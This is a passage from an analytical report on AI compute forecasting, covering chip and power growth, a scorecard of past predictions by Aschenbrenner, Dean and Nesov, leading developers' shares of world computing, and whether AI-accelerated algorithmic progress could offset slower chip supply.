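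One commenter on Nesov's post argues that the slowdown would be milder. The commenter expects chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold a year, which gives 1.56-fold annual growth and shortens the 22 years to about 17. The argument rests partly on falling prices, because chip designers would have to accept lower profits if their customers stopped spending more. Nesov answers that lower margins could cut the cost of a system only once, by at most about 60 percent, which would save less than three years.

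Nesov's calculation applies to a single training system, which a developer pays for with a limited budget. Growth in the world's stock of computing capacity would slow more gradually because new chips add to those already running. Even with level spending, it would not fall to 1.4-fold until the fourth year.

Nesov (2026), in a later forecast in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects model size to follow a similar curve. He estimates that developers could build models with about 2 trillion weights in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. In this forecast, each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before.

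Long construction times could slow growth even while investors are willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies will invest in steps, releasing products to test the returns before committing to larger projects. Larger projects take longer to complete, so each step will take longer than the last. Chip sales show no clear sign of a slowdown yet, but it should appear first in the largest training runs, where the AI Futures Project suspected a pause.

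A newer forecast, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about European AI policy, projects that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a limited supply of EUV lithography machines. It projects about 370 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. Over six years, that averages about 1.5-fold growth a year in power, or twofold in computing if efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year. The forecast assumes about 700 EUV machines in 2031. ASML's newer plans would pass that number in 2030, so lithography may allow somewhat more growth than projected.

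### The record so far

| Forecaster | Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 5 to 10 million H100e shipped in 2024 | 5.2 million | Right, at the low end |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Tens of millions of H100e shipped in 2026 | About 32 million | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest cluster has a million H100e around 2026 | 1.1 million at Colossus 2 | Right |
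| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI uses 5 percent of US electricity in 2026 | About 3 percent before cooling | Somewhat high |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Many hundreds of millions of H100e shipped in 2030 | Needs growth of 1.75-fold a year or more | Open |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Separate caps on chips and power to 2030 | Chips have been scarcer so far | Open |
| Dean, 2025 | Stock of 18 million H100e at end of 2025 | 20 million | Slightly low |
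| Dean, 2025 | Stock of 40 million H100e at end of 2026 | On course for 52 million | Too low |
| Dean, 2025 | Stock of 100 million H100e at end of 2027 | 94 million even with level spending | Probably too low |
| Dean, 2025 | 15 GW for AI at end of 2025 | About 30 GW | Half the later estimate |
| Nesov, 2025 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells at Abilene in 2026 | Power for about 395,000 | Nearly right |
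| Nesov, 2025 | Growth falls to 1.4-fold once spending levels off | Spending is still rising | Untested |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | About 370 GW for AI in 2031 | About 30 GW at start of 2026 | Open |

These results are only partly independent, because most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's chip counts and several predictions extended the same trend. The successful predictions show that the trend lasted two more years, but they are weak evidence about who is right on the slowdown.

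### How long can a developer outgrow the world?

A developer's computing can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the total rises:

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)^t

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. Suppose the share was 12 percent, and that OpenAI grows fourfold a year while the world grows 2.5-fold. Its share then rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, and the time to reach half is:

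t = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.12) ÷ ln 1.6 ≈ 3.0 years

OpenAI would use half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2028 and would need all of it by mid-2030. The dates depend heavily on the world's growth:

| World's growth a year | Years until OpenAI needs half | Years until it needs everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 2.5 times | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.8 times | 1.8 | 2.7 |

A slowdown in chip production would therefore affect the leading developers in two ways, because total computing capacity would grow more slowly and they would run out of other companies' computing to use sooner.

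OpenAI's own plans are less extreme. Epoch AI reports that the company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year and its computing capacity about 3.4-fold. Its share would then be about 22 percent at the end of 2027, close to the 20 percent Dean projected in 2025.

Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. The two companies together had about 18 percent of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. If both grew fourfold a year from then, they would need half of the world's total by early 2028.

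The next table converts Epoch AI's estimates for five developers into shares of the total computing capacity running at the end of 2025. The first two columns use its central estimates and assume totals of 16 million and 12 million H100e, respectively. The last column combines its 90 percent intervals with both totals.

| Developer | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
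| OpenAI | 11 percent | 15 percent | 8 to 18 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 10 percent | 13 percent | 6 to 21 percent |
| Anthropic | 7 percent | 10 percent | 5 to 14 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6 percent | 8 percent | 4 to 14 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 4 percent | 5 percent | 3 to 6 percent |

The estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI is among the better supported, because it is based on power capacity that the company disclosed. Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and got a similar figure, 1.64 million. Neither includes the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add as much as about 25 percent.

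Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it also uses cheaper chips. Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic about 470,000 H100 equivalents, so a total of around a million is plausible.

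The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips each company owns but not how it divides them among uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which includes some use of DeepMind's models. Third parties estimated that Meta split its chips about evenly between advanced AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, before it shifted toward advanced AI.

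Once the leading developers have taken most of the supply, their computing can keep growing fourfold a year only if world production does too. Computing per dollar is improving 30 to 49 percent a year, so spending would have to grow 2.7- to 3.1-fold a year, from a base already close to a trillion dollars.

A single training run could still grow faster than its developer's total computing for a while. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could shift computing into one large run, but it would have less for serving users or testing new ideas.

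### Two paths to 2030

The growth rates people quote for the cloud and for AI chips lead to very different amounts of computing capacity by 2030. Both paths below start from 52 million H100e at the end of 2026.

| End of year | Stock growing 35 percent a year | Stock growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 million H100e | 52 million H100e |
| 2027 | 70 million | 130 million |
| 2028 | 95 million | 325 million |
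| 2029 | 128 million | 813 million |
| 2030 | 173 million | 2,031 million |

The faster path ends with about 12 times as much computing as the slower one. A developer with 12 percent of the faster path's total would have 244 million H100e, more than the whole world would have on the slower path.

A forecast of 35 percent annual growth in the stock of AI chips implies that sales would fall from 32 million H100e this year to 18 million in 2027, a drop of more than 40 percent, and would not recover until 2029. Even if spending stayed level, the stock would reach 309 million H100e by 2030, almost twice what 35 percent growth would produce.

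The faster path is also hard to believe. If efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, AI would need roughly 700 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2030, up from about 57 at the end of 2026. That is more than half the capacity of all US power plants, which Dean put at about 1,280 gigawatts in 2025.

The limits on chip factories imply a path between them. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027 and then 1.8-fold a year, the rate that new factories and better designs could support, they would reach about 470 million H100e in 2030, in line with Aschenbrenner's forecast, and the stock would be about a billion. At the B300's price, improved by 30 percent a year, the chips sold in 2030 alone would cost about $2.8 trillion. Factories could therefore make enough chips to meet that forecast, but customers would have to spend several times as much as they do now.

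### Could better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

AI could keep improving after the supply of chips slows, because a better algorithm can reach the same result with less computing.

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR combined several tests into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

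METR concluded that a change in the growth of training computing could not explain the acceleration, though the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be:

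1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This supports the view that capability can speed up without faster growth in chips. It doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped, because Anthropic's spending on computing was rising about fourfold a year.

Algorithmic progress also depends on computing, since researchers have to test their ideas. Dean expects a leading developer in 2027 to use about 35 percent of its computing for experiments, and only 5 to 10 percent to run the AI systems that do the research. In another reply under Nesov's post, however, a commenter guesses, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed if developers stopped adding computing and staff.

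That delay could matter a great deal if AI research speeds up soon. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Most of the limits on chips, power and money would start to constrain computing growth only after that, so they would have less effect on when such systems first appear than on how many copies companies can run.
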